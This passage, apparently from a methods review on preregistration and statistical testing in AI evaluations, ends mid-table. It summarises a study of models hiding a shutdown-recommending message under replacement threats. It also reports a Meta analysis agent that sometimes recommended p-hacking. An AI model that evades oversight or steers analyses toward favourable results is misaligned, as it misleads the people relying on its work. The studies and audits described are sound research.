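Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, disclose that they hashed their plan in their own repository and did not deposit it with a registry. They studied a rule for saving computation in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The rule is to interrupt the model at intervals, ask for its current answer, and stop once the answer no longer changes. They tested 3,520 versions of it on competition mathematics.

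The plan set three gates. To pass the strictest, a rule had to lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy, use at least 10% fewer tokens (the word fragments a model produces), and use fewer tokens in at least 80% of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. The loosest gate allowed a loss of 3.5 points but required a 30% reduction in tokens. Under the plan, if no rule passed any gate, that would be the finding.

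No rule passed any of them. Only 40 rules kept the loss within 1 point on the problems set aside for selecting a rule, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens.

Mo and colleagues had several ways to avoid this result. On the training problems, 478 rules passed the strictest gate, so had they reported only those problems, they would have reported a success. They could also have changed the weighting. The plan gave each of the 18 combinations equal weight, although some contained 100 problems and others six or eight. With equal weight for each problem instead, the best rule that lost no more than 1 point saved 9.13% of the tokens, just short of the 10% floor. A team that had not fixed the floor in advance might then have lowered it.

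Their appendix headed "Preregistration Text" also shows why an outside copy of the plan is useful, because it mixes the plan with results. According to one sentence in the appendix, nothing passed the strictest gate, even with DEER, a comparison method that uses the model's confidence. The main text reports that DEER passed all three gates. This is probably a slip, but a reader without the original file can't see what the plan itself said.

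Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a system that decides whether a language model should rely on a retrieved document or its own knowledge. Before each of three outside tests, they put the hypotheses, data, scoring program and commands in hashed files. They ran each test once. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

They set the first test aside because its scoring rule turned out to be too lenient. In the second, their system scored 21.8 on one set of questions, while an existing method scored 45.4. They reported this as a failure and traced it to a component that had learned from only one type of question.

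They froze the plan for the third test at 01:28 on 8 October 2026 and amended it at 23:02 the same day, after finding a measurement flaw in earlier data. The amendment added a test of a newer version of the system and kept the older version and all its original measures. They say that before amending the plan they had checked the run's progress but had not read any answers or scores.

After reading the scores, Pham and Tran discovered that the registered scoring program read only the first part of any answer formatted as a list. This hardly affected their own system, which scored about −29 either way, but a simple baseline scored −70.2 under the registered program and −40.2 when the program read whole answers. The correction cut their system's lead from about 41 points to 11, so following the plan exactly would have been more misleading here than departing from it. They made the smaller lead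 their main result, reported both scores and labelled the correction post hoc.

A registered comparison can also be unfair from the start. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, tested a deepfake detector that looks for traces in an image's frequency patterns. They fixed their decision rules under dated labels in Git. One rule required the detector to beat a simpler one before they would test which of its parts helped. On heavily compressed video, it scored 3.66 points lower than the simpler detector on a 100-point scale of how well a detector separates real from fake, so they cancelled the planned follow-up experiments.

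Before accepting the result, Aliyev and Rustamov audited it and found eight defects, four of them biased against their hypothesis. The two detectors had also used different training recipes. Under the simpler detector's recipe, the components of their own detector gained 3.96 points, which eliminated the deficit, though their frequency features still added nothing detectable. Registration had kept them from quietly dropping a bad result, but it had not made the comparison fair. They handled the repairs well, with separate labels for results they had registered, those they had planned after the audit but before the new run, and those they had thought of afterwards.

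### What a deviation report should say

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied what makes language models act in ways that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute. They varied 12 features of simulated workplaces, half of which they called strategic because a scheming AI would have reason to care about them. A threat to replace the AI is strategic, for instance, and the calendar date is not. They collected 628,653 responses from 23 models and had registered the plan on OSF. An appendix declares three deviations:

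| Planned | Done | Reason given | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at least the listed models, including GPT-5 Pro, o1-pro and o3-pro | Left those three out | They cost far more per token than the others | None stated |
| Measure how well the features predict behaviour against the best constant guess | Measured it against a statistical model with no features, fitted by the same method | More principled and consistent | Very minor |
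| Fit separate models to strategic and non-strategic features when looking for trends | Fitted one model to all 12 | Simpler and more consistent | Practically none |

The two statistical changes look harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report how much each one affected the results, and they released the data, so readers can check.

The decision to leave out GPT-5 Pro and o3 Pro is harder to judge. Two of the study's three questions were about whether behaviour changes as models become more capable. The ordinary versions of both models were in the most capable quarter of those tested, so the Pro versions would probably have been there too. Omitting them left less data on the most capable models, where the trend matters most. Cost is a believable reason, and nothing suggests that the results influenced the decision. But the appendix doesn't record whether the team had already seen results when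 it made any of the three changes.

A good report lists every change to the registered plan. For each one, it gives the original wording, the change, the reason, the date, what the researchers had seen by then, and, where they can compute it, the result under both the old and new plans. For the medicines assistant, an entry might read: "The plan limited answers to 1,000 tokens. On 2 June, before scoring any answers, we found that the limit had cut off 41 of them. We raised it to 2,000 for both versions of the assistant and reran all 600 questions. The appendix gives the results under the old limit." A reader who suspects that the company changed the limit to get a better score can compare the two sets of results.

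### Trial runs that cost almost nothing

AI evaluations are quick enough that an evaluator can secretly run one before registering the analysis, which a drug company can't do with a clinical trial. Running 600 questions through two versions of an assistant may take an hour and cost a few dollars. The evaluator can look at the results, choose the scoring rule that favours the new version, register it, and run everything again. At temperature 0 most of the answers will be the same, so the registered test only confirms what the evaluator already knew, even though the plan and its date are genuine.

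According to Thomas and colleagues, the problem arises because preregistration protects a study only if the data don't exist yet. Once a company has released a language model, anyone can query it at any time. As Vaccaro reports, Horton and colleagues concluded in 2023 that preregistration has little to offer when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues instead that cheap reruns make a commitment more necessary. She points out that researchers who combine published studies can also redo their analysis for free, and they now widely register their plans. That is a fair precedent for asking people to register, but it doesn't show that registration catches someone who ran the analysis first.

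Published code lets others repeat the analysis that the researchers chose, but it doesn't show what else the researchers tried. Others could search for alternatives themselves, though few reviewers have the time.

Forbidding trial runs isn't practical, because evaluators need them. In the first versions of their simulated workplaces, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no bad behaviour, so they had to keep changing the scenarios until some appeared. Adjusting scenarios this way can produce a spurious effect. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that includes a threat to the AI until the AI misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat present.

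To avoid this, they tested each change on random combinations of the 12 features and on randomly chosen models. This gave them no reason to favour one feature over another while tuning. They believe this protects their comparisons between features, although the scenarios remain unlike ordinary use. The medicines company could similarly tune its prompts and judge on other questions and leave the 600 untouched until the plan is in the registry, although outsiders could not check that it had done so.

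### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to restore the missing guarantee. Their protocol has the researcher commit to a model that nobody can query yet:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as necessary.
2. Register the complete plan, together with a definition of which future models are eligible and how to choose among them.
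3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

The definition has to be exact enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark score and the share of unusable outputs. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family, and when the researcher may give up on a model and move to the next. Otherwise the researcher could still adjust the choice of model after seeing results.

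The protocol assumes that the researcher can't use the model before its release, which is true for most academics but not for the developer's own staff or for outside testers with early access. It also assumes that a configuration tuned to give a false result on one model will usually not give that result on the next.

Testing the second assumption required questions with known answers. In one task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by a person or an AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so none should be AI-written. In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the days to change anyone's diet, so the second day should have fewer calories in about half the pairs.

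Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations varied settings such as the temperature, the number of items per prompt, and whether the prompt leaned towards the false answer. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model to come out.

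The next model blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). The 95% intervals are wide, at 54% to 88% for the reviews and 58% to 84% for the diaries.

They also followed their own protocol. They registered on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

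The paper doesn't compare these numbers with how often configurations crossed the 53% line overall. In its table for the diaries, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) crossed the line. A configuration that had hacked one model crossed it on the next model 27% of the time, which is hardly more often. On the reviews, 12% of all usable results crossed the line, compared with 26% after a hack. So the diary hacks seem to have been mostly luck, while some of the review hacks seem to have exploited a weakness that several models shared.

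If a hack works by luck, registering the plan and then running the same model on new diaries might block it as well as waiting for a new model would. Thomas and colleagues compared the next model with a second measurement on the same model, but only for real effects, where the two did about equally well.

The threshold for counting a result as a hack was also low. By the paper's own calculation, a result on 100 diary pairs becomes significant at 59%, and only two of the 184 results reached that level, both from the same Gemini model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small shifts than about a researcher who searches hundreds of prompts until one gives a significant result.

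The protocol held up reasonably well against simple attempts to beat it. When the researcher registered the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had hacked the most models so far, at least 60% of hacks still failed on the next model. With models from only one provider, at least half failed, though some of those groups were very small. Committing to a configuration in advance is essential, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations. Someone who waits for a newer model and then searches will often find a configuration that hacks it.

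A researcher could also register many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. If each plan has a 27% chance of carrying over and the plans are independent, the chance that at least one of five carries over is 79%. Similar plans would tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but the risk is another reason to use a registry that limits duplicates and makes plans public.

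A researcher who registered an analysis on a random day in the period studied would have had a median wait of only about ten days until the next release.

A bigger limitation is that Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label texts, where any good model will do. The medicines company wants to know about build 4.2.0, so testing the next build wouldn't answer its question. It could still use the protocol for its judge by registering the grading prompt and then grading with the first eligible model released afterwards. That would stop it from tuning the judge until the new version looked good.

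### Auditing what the agent did

An agent that does the analysis leaves a log, which may show a search that the final report leaves out. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta analyse A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. The language model decides which procedures to run, and ordinary code computes every number.

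That arrangement keeps the model from inventing figures but not from choosing among them. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked for it more or less directly, as in the prompt "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" A four-week experiment contains 22 such periods, and the agent can check them all in seconds, whereas an analyst might once have given up after a few.

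Meta now audits completed sessions for signs that someone searched across metrics or time periods for a significant result, added exclusions after seeing the data, or extended an experiment after seeing how it was going. Staff may look at anything when tracking down a fault, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment began. Without a plan made in advance, the audit could not distinguish planned comparisons from opportunistic ones.

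Daley and colleagues don't report how often the audit finds problems or raises false alarms, or whether people changed their behaviour. The best evidence that such audits can work still comes from the AI auditor in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, though the searches it caught were blatant.

For AI evaluations, session logs could also help verify the pilot history that Vaccaro's template asks for, which otherwise depends on the researcher's honesty. But the logs would cover only work done inside the audited system. If an employee tried twenty analyses with another tool and brought only the best one to the company's agent, the log would show only that one.

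## Matching the estimator to the claim and to both sides of a comparison

A registered plan can still specify the wrong calculation. Aliyev and Rustamov fixed their comparison of two deepfake detectors in advance, and learned only afterwards that the detectors had used different training recipes. Estimator matching guards against this kind of error. The term has no settled definition. Here it means that the estimator must estimate the quantity the claim is about, and that the evaluator must use the same estimator for every system or study in the comparison.

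A comparison can meet one requirement and fail the other. Scoring two models on GSM8K with the strict answer rule treats them alike, but the score also depends on whether a model writes a dollar sign, which is a problem if the claim is about arithmetic. If an evaluator instead scores one model with the flexible rule and copies the other's score from a paper that used the strict rule, only the first model's score is a good measure of arithmetic.

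Evaluators should decide which estimator fits the claim, and how to apply it to both sides of the comparison, before they see results. Otherwise a team whose own model scores badly will probably find any bug in its scoring script, but may never check whether the same bug lowered the rival's score.

The order of work also matters when a replication disputes a published effect. Suppose a paper compares the best of five prompts that use a technique with a single ordinary prompt, and reports that the technique adds 6 points of accuracy. A sceptic gathers new questions, uses one fixed prompt on each side, and finds a gain of 1 point. Because both the data and the estimator have changed, the sceptic can't tell which change accounts for the 5-point difference.

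The sceptic should therefore run the original estimator on the new questions first. If it gives about 6 points again, the two datasets agree and the dispute is about the estimator. If it gives 1 point, the effect has failed to replicate even with the original estimator. The sceptic should then use the better estimator to measure how much the technique itself adds. This order also makes it harder for a sceptic who wants a null result to get one by picking a "better" estimator with little power. Getting 6 points twice doesn't show that the paper is right, since a biased estimator can give the same wrong answer on both datasets.

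### Paired and independent tests

The two models from the first section answered the same 1,000 questions, and only one of them was right on 150. Suppose both were right on 700 of the others:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 90 | 790 |
| A wrong | 60 | 150 | 210 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Model A scores 79% and model B 76%. An evaluator who keeps only those two percentages has to treat them as coming from two separate sets of questions. The standard error of the difference is then

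√(0.79 × 0.21 / 1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0187, or 1.87 points.

The paired calculation uses the discordance rate d, the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, together with the difference δ:

√((d − δ²) / n) = √((0.15 − 0.03²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0122, or 1.22 points.

The estimated difference is 3 points in both analyses, but its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points in the paired analysis and from −0.7 to 6.7 in the independent one. Pairing narrows the interval because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation from question selection. The evaluator would need about 2,340 questions for each model to reach the same precision with separate sets of questions.

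The independent analysis gives a wider interval, so it is the cautious choice for someone claiming that A is better. But the wider interval helps a developer who hopes to report that an update changed nothing, and the developer can get it just by leaving the question-by-question results out of the analysis.

In *TACET*, Abuah (2026) states the null hypotheses of three exact tests for data like these. The third test needs groups of related questions, so suppose the 1,000 questions came from ten textbooks.

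| Test | Null hypothesis | p in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | Being right has nothing to do with which model answered, so the right answers fall between the two models as in a random split | 0.12 |
| McNemar's test | Each question that only one model got right was equally likely to favour either model, independently of the others | 0.018 |
| Cluster sign-flip test | Each textbook's net lead could as easily have gone the other way | 0.37 |

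The last p-value depends on how A's 30-question lead is spread across the books. The net leads are +24, +9, +5, +4, +3, −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the ten books' leads, and 378 of them give a total at least as far from zero as 30. Most of A's lead comes from one book, so the test provides little evidence that A is better on textbooks in general. If A had led by 3 questions in every book, only two patterns of signs would have given a total that far from zero, and p would have been 0.002.

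### The resampling unit

McNemar's test treats the question as the randomly sampled unit, while the sign-flip test treats the textbook as that unit. The question may be a suitable unit if the claim covers new questions from the same ten books, but if the claim covers other books, the unit is the book, however many questions each one contains.

*When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which this choice determines the conclusion. The team tested a robot-control model on simulated kitchen tasks. At each of 263 points in the simulation, the model proposed eight candidate actions, and the team asked how much selecting well among them could improve on selecting at random. An "oracle", which selected knowing how the candidates had turned out, gained 1.40 percentage points over random selection.

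Liu and colleagues estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws units from the data at random with replacement, recalculates the result many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. When they resampled individual points, the interval for the oracle's gain ran from 0.31 to 2.60. When they resampled whole episodes, each of which can contain several points, it ran from −0.25 to 3.40. A reader given only the first interval would conclude that better selection helps. They report both intervals and, under their registered rule, call the evidence weak and inconclusive.

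Larger units don't always widen the interval. The model's own selector did 1.66 points worse than random choice, and the interval for that difference was narrower by episode (−2.49 to −0.71) than by point (−2.97 to −0.31). Both intervals exclude zero, so the finding that the selector did worse doesn't depend on the unit.

The unit of analysis matters more as the number of comparisons grows. Abuah tested all 8,911 pairs of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair tasks. The 468 tasks in the analysis come from only 12 code repositories. With the task as the unit, 6,467 of the differences passed Bonferroni's correction, which divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests. With the repository as the unit, none could pass, because 12 repositories allow only 4,096 sign patterns. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, which is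 far above the corrected cut-off.

Despite that result, the leaderboard can still support claims about these particular tasks, because such claims need no assumption about other repositories. But a claim about software repair in general rests on 12 repositories, and nearly half of the tasks come from one of them, Django.

Abuah also simulated leaderboards of six equally skilled systems, each better suited to some repositories than others. With the task as the unit, 66% of the simulated leaderboards showed at least one false difference even after Bonferroni's correction, which adjusts for the number of tests but not for counting related tasks as independent. With the repository as the unit, 1.6% did.

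The same problem arises when one task yields many comparisons. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) compared how AI agents handle the same task in different languages. Ten languages give 45 pairs per task, and a quirk of the task can affect all 45. The researchers resampled tasks because resampling pairs would have made the intervals far too narrow.

Changing what counts as one observation can change the estimand as well as its uncertainty. Abuah gives the example of two groups of 25 programs, with four checks on each program. Both groups pass 90 of 100 checks. In one group the ten failures are in ten different programs, so 15 of 25 programs pass every check. In the other they are in three programs, so 22 of 25 pass every check. Fisher's test gives p = 1.00 on the checks and p = 0.051 on the programs. Both calculations are correct, but a user who needs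 a working program cares about the comparison of programs.

### The best of many against a single setting

Suppose two models are equally good, with an expected score of 70% on 1,000 questions. A developer tries ten equally good prompts on its own model, reports the highest score, and runs the rival once. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above their mean, so the developer can expect to lead by about 2.2 points. In practice, the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected lead is still about 1.6 points.

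Deep networks have a less obvious version of this advantage. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how well speech models preserve the acoustic distances between vowels. A perfect match scores 1, and untrained networks score about 0.5. Many of the trained models have 25 layers, any of which can supply the score, while the simple acoustic features they were compared with have only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that reporting each model's best layer accounted for 46% of the trained models' lead of 0.056.

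They repeated the exercise with three image models. When each model used its best layer, ResNet-50 scored 0.731 and beat the raw image pixels, which scored 0.693. When all three models used a layer at the same relative depth, ResNet-50 fell to 0.605 and the pixels beat every model. The second comparison isn't neutral either, because a fixed depth may understate the score of a model whose most useful layer lies elsewhere. The pixels also came out ahead with a leave-one-out choice of layer, which was designed to keep the choice separate from the scoring.

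The robot study shows how large the selection effect can be. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate action twice. Choosing the best candidate and scoring it on the same runs gave a gain of 7.1 points over random choice. The 1.40 points reported above come from cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the candidate and another to score it. With only two runs per candidate, cross-fitting will miss some candidates that are better, so the true room for improvement may lie between the two figures.

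Reporting the best score from many settings is valid when the claim is about what a model can do with a well-chosen prompt. Both models in a comparison then need the same amount of searching, and the evaluator should choose each prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. Without the second set, equal searching can still favour the model whose scores vary more from prompt to prompt.

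### Unequal budgets

Mukherjee and colleagues recorded the sequence of tools an agent called, such as translating, searching and finishing, and scored the similarity of two sequences from 0 to 1. When an agent was given the same task twice in the same language, the similarity was only 0.63 to 0.80, so the effect of language is the gap between same-language and cross-language similarity.

Reusing an old run as a repeat saves compute, but the old run may have had a different token budget, the limit on how much the model can write. A smaller budget cuts sequences short, and short sequences tend to look more alike. The gap was 0.0625 with unmatched budgets, after an adjustment for sequence length, and 0.0861 in the final analysis, which is 38% larger.

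An appendix attributes that whole change to the budget, but the main results don't support this. The gap rose from 0.0625 to 0.0878 when the budgets were matched, though even that step compares 15 combinations of model and benchmark with 16. The final figure also reflects a fourth model and a stricter rule for empty sequences. The direction of the bias depended on the length adjustment too. Without it, the gap shrank from 0.1264 to 0.1054 when the budgets were matched. This is a small example of the replication problem, because several things changed together and the exact effect of the budget can't be isolated.

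Giving every model the same token limit doesn't always make a comparison fair, because the limit may cut off only the wordier models mid-answer. Mukherjee and colleagues checked for this and found that their limit of 4,096 tokens truncated at most 0.63% of any model's runs.

The two sides of a comparison can also have unequal amounts of data. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared ways of estimating how many Koreans in each age and sex group use services such as YouTube. Reusing the previous year's survey, which had 9,699 respondents, gave an average error of 3.67 points. A multilevel model, which lets small groups borrow information from the others, had an error of 8.76 points with 50 new respondents. When Kim cut the old survey to the size of the new sample, its error was larger than the model's at every size tested. With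 800 respondents on each side, the old survey's error was 5.63 points and the model's was 3.02.

Both comparisons are useful. Someone who already owns the old survey should use it before paying for 50 interviews, but finding out which method makes better use of the same data requires the matched comparison.

### The spread across splits and the error of the mean

Kim also tested respondents generated by language models, after correcting their answers against the real sample. The hardest task was to estimate results for groups absent from the sample. Over 200 random draws of 50 real respondents, the corrected AI answers had an average error 1.56 points lower than the multilevel model's.

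The Monte Carlo standard error of that average was 0.08, so the average advantage was almost 20 standard errors from zero. But the middle 95% of the individual differences, from −3.79 to +0.47, included zero because the AI answers did worse in 7.5% of the draws. Kim's registered rule required this range to exclude zero, so Kim concluded that the method had no established advantage. Using the standard error instead of the range would have led to a different conclusion in 22 of the 108 registered comparisons. Kim kept the registered rule and reported the average with its standard error.

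The readings differ because the standard error of an average over 200 draws is the spread of the draws divided by √200 (about 14). With 20,000 draws, the standard error would fall to about 0.008, but the spread would not change. An evaluator with enough computing time can therefore make almost any average difference "significant".

The standard error of the mean suits a claim that one method is better on average, while the spread suits a claim that it will do better for a user with only one sample or one training run. Neither supports a claim about a different population, because all 200 draws came from the same survey. The same limit applies to an AI evaluation that splits one benchmark 200 ways.

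### Having software enforce the test

Abuah's Tacet is a small language, built into Python, that checks whether a test fits the structure of the data. The analyst declares what counts as one observation and the level at which observations are independent. For SWE-bench Verified, one observation is a submission's patch for one task, and the level of independence is the repository.

The analyst can also declare how the labels relate, for instance that each task belongs to one repository. A type checker, a program that looks for errors before the main program runs, then works out the right test without reading any results:

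1. It finds the labels on which the two samples differ. For two submissions, that is the submission's name.
2. It asks whether the remaining labels still identify each observation. The task does, so the samples are paired.
3. It asks whether both samples come from one and the same repository. If they don't, the data are clustered.
4. It selects the sign-flip test for paired and clustered data, McNemar's test for data that are only paired, and Fisher's test for data that are neither.

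If the analyst asks for Fisher's test on two submissions, Tacet stops with the message that "these observations are paired+clustered, and Fisher exact assumes independent." It also stops if the data are clustered but not paired, because it has no test for that case. It permanently marks any sample that the analyst selected by looking at outcomes, and a marked sample cannot be used in one-sided tests or in place of a registered comparison.

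All of this depends on what the analyst declares. An analyst who doesn't mention repositories will get McNemar's test, which changes the p-value by a factor of up to 48 for neighbouring entries on the leaderboard. Tacet also accepts p-values calculated elsewhere without checking them, and it can't detect tests that were run and then deleted, or rows that were removed before the data was loaded.

Tacet also can't check whether a shared label means the same thing on both sides of a comparison. It would accept two runs with different token budgets as a matched pair if their task labels agreed. So it can enforce the declared test, but it would miss most of the mismatches described above. Abuah also hasn't measured how often Tacet rejects valid analyses, or tried it with outside analysts.

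### When the same estimator treats systems differently

Mukherjee and colleagues used a single text pattern to extract tool calls from every model in their study. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found nothing readable in 76.4% of runs. The model often wrote a sentence such as "We will use Translate" instead of the fixed format that the pattern could match. Its measured accuracy was below 2%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised that figure 26-fold, but accuracy on the readable answers hardly changed, so most of the gain came from more answers being readable.

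The same pattern also inflated GPT-OSS-120B's scores for agreement across languages. Two empty sequences count as identical, so the model had the two highest raw scores. Every model was scored with the same estimator, but it pushed this one far down on one measure and to the top on another. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend reporting the share of unreadable outputs with every headline score, and leaving a model unranked if that share is above about 20%.

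Khaous and Wisniewski separate the average effect of an evaluation choice on all systems' scores from the differences in its effect between systems. Only these differences can change a ranking. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised every score, but the six weakest systems gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224, even though they were all scored on the same categories.

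They also found that they had summarised each vowel by the mean on the model side but by the median in the acoustic reference. They predicted that using the median on both sides would narrow the trained models' lead over simple acoustic features. The lead widened by 0.004 instead, but the interval includes zero, so the data show no clear change. Their explanation is that the recordings the median discounts in the acoustic reference are not the outliers in the simple acoustic features. Using the same estimator on both sides therefore does not guarantee that it discounts the same recordings.

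An evaluator can look for such problems by scoring a sample of each system's outputs by hand and comparing the scoring program's error rates across systems. A pooled error rate would hide differences like the one in Pham and Tran's evaluation, where the scoring program they had registered barely affected their own system's score but took 30 points off the baseline's.

Sending two models the same bare text can make a comparison unfair, because developers train models with different chat templates and the missing template may put one model at a disadvantage. If the claim is about the models as people use them, the evaluator can pre-register the rule that each model gets its developer's documented template.

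## How an equivalence test works

Suppose an evaluator has scored two versions of a model with the same estimator on the same questions, and the difference is not significant. This does not show that the update changed nothing, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference. The data may be just as unsurprising if there were a difference of 2 points. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that such a result can arise because any difference is too small to matter, or because the sample is too small or too noisy to reveal one that does matter.

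Researchers commonly mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a single psychology journal, and almost all of these articles based the claim on a non-significant result.

Because no amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero, an equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin. The evaluator sets this margin in advance as the largest difference too small to matter. The test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the evaluator may claim equivalence only if the data rule that out. A small, noisy evaluation therefore makes equivalence harder to claim, whereas it would make the claim easier if a non-significant difference were treated as evidence of equivalence.

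### From generic drugs to two one-sided tests

The method comes from drug testing. Before a generic drug can replace the original, its manufacturer has to show that the two deliver about the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood. For years, the standard analysis was to test for a difference and, if none was found, check that the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed what was wrong with this analysis.

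The "power approach", which people still propose, counts two drugs as equivalent if the difference between them isn't significant and the estimated power is high enough. This rule can reject equivalence when the evidence for it gets stronger. Schuirmann's example has a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference isn't significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the drugs count as equivalent. If a better study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the drugs no longer count as equivalent, even though this study provides far stronger evidence that the difference is below 20.

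The power approach also doesn't control the error that matters, which is finding two drugs equivalent when they aren't. When the drugs differ by the full margin, it can lead to a false finding of equivalence up to 6% of the time in a small study. In larger studies that rate rises to 12% and eventually approaches 20%.

Schuirmann compared it with a procedure now known as TOST, for "two one-sided tests". Let δ be the true difference, new version minus old, and let m be the margin. Each test has its own null hypothesis:

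- Lower test: δ ≤ −m. The new version is worse by at least the margin.
- Upper test: δ ≥ +m. The new version is better by at least the margin.

If D is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

z_lower = (D + m) / SE

z_upper = (D − m) / SE.

z_lower and z_upper are ordinary test statistics, except that they measure the distance from −m and +m instead of from zero. With a large sample, the lower test rejects its null hypothesis at the 5% level if z_lower is above 1.645, and the upper test does so if z_upper is below −1.645. Small samples need the slightly larger cut-offs of the t distribution. The evaluator declares equivalence only if both tests reject.

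The two tests can also be run as a single check on a confidence interval. The lower test rejects when D − 1.645 × SE is above −m, and the upper test rejects when D + 1.645 × SE is below +m. Those two quantities are the ends of the 90% confidence interval, so both tests reject exactly when the whole interval lies between −m and +m. Schuirmann credits this version to Westlake.

A 90% interval keeps the test's error rate to at most 5% because the new version can't be both worse by the margin and better by the margin. If it is worse by the margin, the evaluator can wrongly declare equivalence only if the lower test rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the upper test to reject as well can't make that error more likely. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), which recommends TOST for checking whether a language model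 can stand in for human respondents, states the general rule that the probability of A and B both happening is never more than the probability of A. For the evaluator who ran 20 tests and reported the best one, any single success was enough, so running more tests made an error more likely.

For the same reason, the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values. Hauck and Anderson had proposed using the difference between them, which gives more power. Schuirmann objected that a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 would then have a combined p-value of 0.04 and pass, even though neither test was close to significant.

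### A worked example

An evaluator wants to know whether an update has changed a model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Both versions answer the same 2,000 questions. Only the old version is right on 120 of them, and only the new version is right on 110.

The observed difference is (110 − 120) / 2,000, or −0.5 points. The discordance rate is 230 / 2,000 = 0.115, and the paired formula gives

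SE = √((0.115 − 0.005²) / 2,000) ≈ 0.0076, or 0.76 points.

The test statistics are

z_lower = (−0.5 + 2) / 0.76 ≈ 1.98, with p ≈ 0.024

z_upper = (−0.5 − 2) / 0.76 ≈ −3.30, with p ≈ 0.0005.

Both tests reject, so the two versions are equivalent in accuracy within 2 points, with p ≈ 0.024. The 90% interval, from about −1.75 to +0.75, also lies within the 2-point margin.

Suppose instead that the evaluator had used only 400 questions and found nearly the same rates, with 24 answers going from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right. The observed difference is again −0.5 points, but the standard error is 1.70 points and the 90% interval runs from about −3.3 to +2.3. The p-values are 0.19 for the lower test and 0.07 for the upper one, so neither test rejects its null hypothesis. The update may have lowered the model's accuracy by 3 points or raised it by 2.

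McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.55 on the large sample and 0.88 on the small one. An evaluator who reads a high p-value as evidence of equivalence would think the small sample provides stronger evidence, even though it provides almost none.

The 400-question evaluation could not have established equivalence. At that discordance rate, the 90% interval extends about 2.8 points on either side of the observed difference, so it wouldn't fit inside a 2-point margin even if the two versions had tied. Schuirmann considered this a virtue of the method. "There is such a thing as an inadequate study," he wrote, and he thought such a study should have no chance of establishing equivalence.

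Even the large sample supports only a claim about average accuracy. On 230 questions, one version is right and the other is wrong. These include 120 answers that changed from right to wrong, and the two versions are not equivalent for someone who relied on one of them.

If the claim is about textbooks in general, the standard error has to be based on books, as before, and the interval may no longer fit within the equivalence margin.

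### Four possible outcomes

Lakens recommends running the equivalence test alongside the usual test for a difference. Each can succeed or fail, which makes four combinations. The table shows them for a margin of 2 points:

| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p for a difference | 90% interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 120 | 110 | 0.55 | −1.75 to +0.75 | Equivalent, and no difference detected |
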